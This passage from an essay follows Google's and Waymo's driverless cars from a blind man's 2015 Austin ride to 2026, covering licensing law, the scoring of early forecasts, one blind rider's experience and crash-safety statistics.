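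Unlike the Morgan Hill drive, the Austin ride had no safety driver or police escort. A fault could have ended in a crash with a blind man inside, so Google must have trusted its software far more than it did in 2012. That trust is better evidence of progress than the ride itself, because one short trip without a mishap shows very little. Google also had more experience, since its cars had covered more than a million miles by the end of 2015, up from 200,000 in early 2012.

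Google kept the ride quiet until December 2016, when it turned the project into Waymo and called the trip "the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads". This was the kind of ride Google's 2012 film had led people to imagine, but the company did it only once before going back to supervised driving. Its cars drove another million miles with test drivers aboard between the ride and the announcement.

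### The licence problem

While the Austin ride was still a secret, California was deciding whether to allow such rides. SB 1298 had left the rules to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and the department's draft rules for everyday use of the cars required a steering wheel and a licensed driver. According to a Bloomberg article that PropertyCasualty360 republished, the regulators thought the cars were not yet smart enough to get around town without a driver ready to take over. Bryan Bashin, who ran the LightHouse for the Blind in San Francisco and uses a white cane, told Bloomberg that a driverless car would be among the biggest advances for blind people "since talking computers or even Braille".

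The draft rule would have excluded the people Sergey Brin had said the cars would serve. Mahan made this point to Bloom in February 2016. If the law required a licensed driver, he said, "I could not go any place in that vehicle without someone accompanying me." He also said he didn't miss the pedals or the steering wheel. The 2012 Prius had both, so he was probably thinking of a later ride. Bloom's viewers could not have known that he had already ridden alone on a public road in Texas.

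Mahan was speaking just after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for vehicles, agreed with Google that the car's software could count as its driver under federal law. Chris Urmson had petitioned the agency in November 2015, and Korosec (2016) reported its answer in *The Artificial Intelligence in Google’s Self-Driving Cars Now Qualifies as Legal Driver*. Google wanted the software to count as the driver because it thought a wheel and pedals made the car less safe, since a passenger could use them to override a better decision by the software.

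The letter left legal obstacles in place for Mahan. Paul Hemmersbaugh, the agency's chief counsel, wrote that Google would still have to certify that its system met standards meant for cars with human drivers, and that the agency needed a way to verify that it did. The agency also had no say over who needs a driving licence, because the states decide that.

California changed its rules in 2018 so that, from 2 April, companies could apply to run cars with no driver aboard. In October, the state gave Waymo a permit for driverless tests.

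The licence question is still not fully settled. The National Federation of the Blind is campaigning for H.R. 4419, the Autonomous Vehicle Accessibility Act, which Greg Stanton, a Democrat, and Brian Mast, a Republican, reintroduced in Congress. It would bar states from requiring passengers to hold a driving licence in cars that need no human driver. Blind people already use Waymo's cars without one, so the bill would change little for them at first. It would probably matter more in states that have yet to write rules, and for privately owned cars, where a state could treat a lone passenger as the driver.

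### From Phoenix to Morgan Hill?

Waymo began its public service in Arizona, carrying selected members of the public around Phoenix from April 2017 with safety drivers in the cars. It started driverless tests there that autumn. Its paid service opened in December 2018, still mostly with safety drivers. In late 2019, Waymo began sending driverless cars to some of its existing customers. The Federation gives that date for the start of paid rides, but they had begun about a year earlier. On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened the driverless service to everyone within its service area, the mapped zone in which a robotaxi company accepts trips.

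Waymo tested its cars with blind passengers. *Meet Max*, a Waymo publicity page, describes a legally blind history teacher in Phoenix who took his first self-driving ride in March 2019. He looked forward to a time when "I could jump in my car, and go wherever I want." The service that opened to everyone 19 months later covered only part of the Phoenix area, and passengers rode in Waymo's cars, not their own.

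Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Austin followed in 2025, almost ten years after Mahan's ride there. On 14 October 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that by November Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

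Morgan Hill, about 20 miles south of central San Jose, is probably still outside Waymo's Bay Area service zone. In May 2026 Waymo extended the zone deeper into San Jose and into neighbouring Campbell and Cupertino, bringing it to just over 330 square miles, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo expands driverless service deeper into South Bay* (2026). Waymo does have permission to serve Morgan Hill. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in August that the second of two state agencies had approved the rest of the region, but that the company would expand gradually.

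Waymo's *Redefine how you move around the San Francisco Bay Area* describes the service as running from San Francisco "down to San Jose". Waymo enlarged the zone again at the end of October. But Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the Bay Area shared that added area with four other markets, so the new territory is unlikely to reach Morgan Hill. If it doesn't, nobody can yet repeat Mahan's errands there without a human driver.

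### How the forecasts turned out

How accurate the 2011 and 2012 forecasts look depends on the kind of ride they described. The table compares them with three milestones. Members of the public could ride with a safety driver from April 2017 and without one in part of Phoenix from October 2020. They cannot yet take a driverless ride anywhere they like.

| Forecast | Deadline | With a safety driver | Driverless in one area | Driverless anywhere |
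|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson (2011): consumers get the technology in about a decade | 2021 | Met | Met | Missed |
| Brin (2012): ordinary people can "experience" the cars within five years | September 2017 | Met | Missed by three years | Missed |
| Brin (2012): broader use "several years" after 2013 | 2016 to 2020 | Met on a small scale | Met only at the latest date | Missed |
| Brin (2012), in the Associated Press: commercially available within a decade | September 2022 | Met | Met | Missed |
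| Press version of Brin (2012): on the market for everyone within five years | September 2017 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Brin's prediction that the years could be counted on one hand came true with about five months to spare, but only because "experience" is such a loose term. Waymo chose its first riders, all of whom lived around Phoenix. An employee sat at the wheel, so for a blind person the ride was not much different from one in a taxi.

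Urmson's forecast was the most accurate, right to within a year if a robotaxi counts as reaching consumers. The Associated Press version of Brin's forecast was also right if "commercially available" means that people can buy a ride, but not if it means that they can buy a car, because in 2022 no dealer sold one that could drive without a person ready to take over. Korosec reported in 2016 that Google hoped to commercialise its cars by 2020, and it did so in the last three months of that year.

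Sergeant Hoefling, who expected a long wait, and Eric Bridges, who imagined an empty taxi turning up, gave no dates but also judged well.

### What it is like to ride blind

In the National Federation of the Blind's 2026 account, an Arizona member describes his 14-mile Waymo commute across Phoenix. His phone reads the app aloud. To find the car, he holds the phone in front of him while the app announces which way to walk and how many feet are left. The phone vibrates when he reaches the right spot. On a noisy street he can make the car play a melody or honk, and he finds the horn a little more reliable.

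During the ride, a voice names each street as the car turns onto it and explains stops with phrases like "Waiting for intersection to clear". The rider can call a human agent through the app at any time. Waymo's newest vehicle, a van called the Ojai, also has basic Braille labels on its door buttons.

His main complaints are about pickups and drop-offs. On the morning he describes, the pickup point was across the street from his house. A setting meant to limit how far he has to walk sometimes fails, and he has had to walk almost a quarter of a mile through busy areas. Cars have dropped him in alleys, near dumpsters and across a busy street from his destination. He has always found his way, but he warns readers that skill in getting around without sight is "not optional".

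Mahan's 2012 trip did not reveal this problem because Google had prepared every stop in advance. A robotaxi has to find a place to stop at an address its passenger has just entered.

The writer is friendly to Waymo, so his criticism of the drop-off points is easier to trust than his praise. Waymo invited him to try the Ojai, and he is legislative director of the Arizona branch of the Federation, whose national leaders joined the company in honouring Stanton for his work on H.R. 4419.

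### How safe are the cars?

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. The company reports that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found a large difference in a study of about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. These figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's 82 percent, which counts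 only crashes that hurt someone.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so crash figures from earlier driving may not apply to the cars now on the road. He also objected to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff help when one has trouble.

The cars do worse around roadworks on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026, after cars drove into construction zones. It changed the software and resumed the trips from late July. On 5 November 2026, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

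On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody was hurt, and then stopped driverless freeway trips in every city. The Arizona writer's commute used a freeway, so for now he has to take surface streets.

### Why did it take so long?

Regulation is the easiest explanation to test, because the states had different rules. It slowed driverless cars in California, which did not allow driverless tests until 2018. The state's two agencies still approve expansions separately, and nine months passed between their decisions on the rest of the Bay Area. But the law does not explain the delays in Texas and Arizona. Texas had no law specific to self-driving cars in 2015, and Google did not follow Mahan's ride with a service in Austin. In Arizona, Waymo took three years to get from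 its first driverless tests to a service for everyone.

Cost does not explain the first date well either. Google spent about 1.1 billion dollars on the project between 2009 and 2015, and it could afford more. Money has probably mattered more since 2020, when the question became how many cars to build. Waymo had 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026. At half a million rides a week, each car makes about 18 trips a day, so Waymo cannot serve many more people without buying more cars.

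The need to map each city does more to explain where people can ride than when they could start. In May 2026 Waymo expected its service areas to total just over 1,400 square miles, about 0.04 percent of the land area of the United States. But mapping a few dozen square miles does not take long for a company whose parent had already photographed most of the country's streets. Testing probably takes longer. Waymo was still validating its technology in Sacramento when it received approval to carry passengers there.

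Rare events are a stronger explanation. Before the Austin ride, Google had prepared its software for cases as odd as a couple on unicycles, but afterward its cars still went back to driving with people aboard. Eleven years later, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars that kept meeting situations "they have no script to handle" as Waymo entered new cities.

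Some of the problems involve common situations. Roadworks had already stopped Google's Prius in Las Vegas in 2012, and the cars on Route 101 did worse by driving into them. Mahan's car handled a school bus in 2015, but two federal agencies opened investigations in January 2026 because Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. John Leonard worried in 2011 about how software would handle the unexpected, and this turned out to be much of what took so long.

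Because crashes are rare, it is also hard to prove that a car is safe. Insurers put the rate for human drivers at 4.06 crashes per million miles. If crashes happen at random, an average driver would have a 44 percent chance of covering 200,000 miles without one, so Google's record in 2012 could not have shown that its software was better than a human driver, even if nobody had been supervising it. A car would need to go about 740,000 miles without a crash to make luck an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 percent threshold.

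Deaths are far rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so the same calculation gives 250 to 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's driverless total reached that range only in 2026.

Waymo opened in Phoenix with far fewer driverless miles than that kind of proof would require. It had to judge from tests and supervised driving when the risk was low enough, and it had good reason to be careful. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had to suspend its service after a single accident in 2023.
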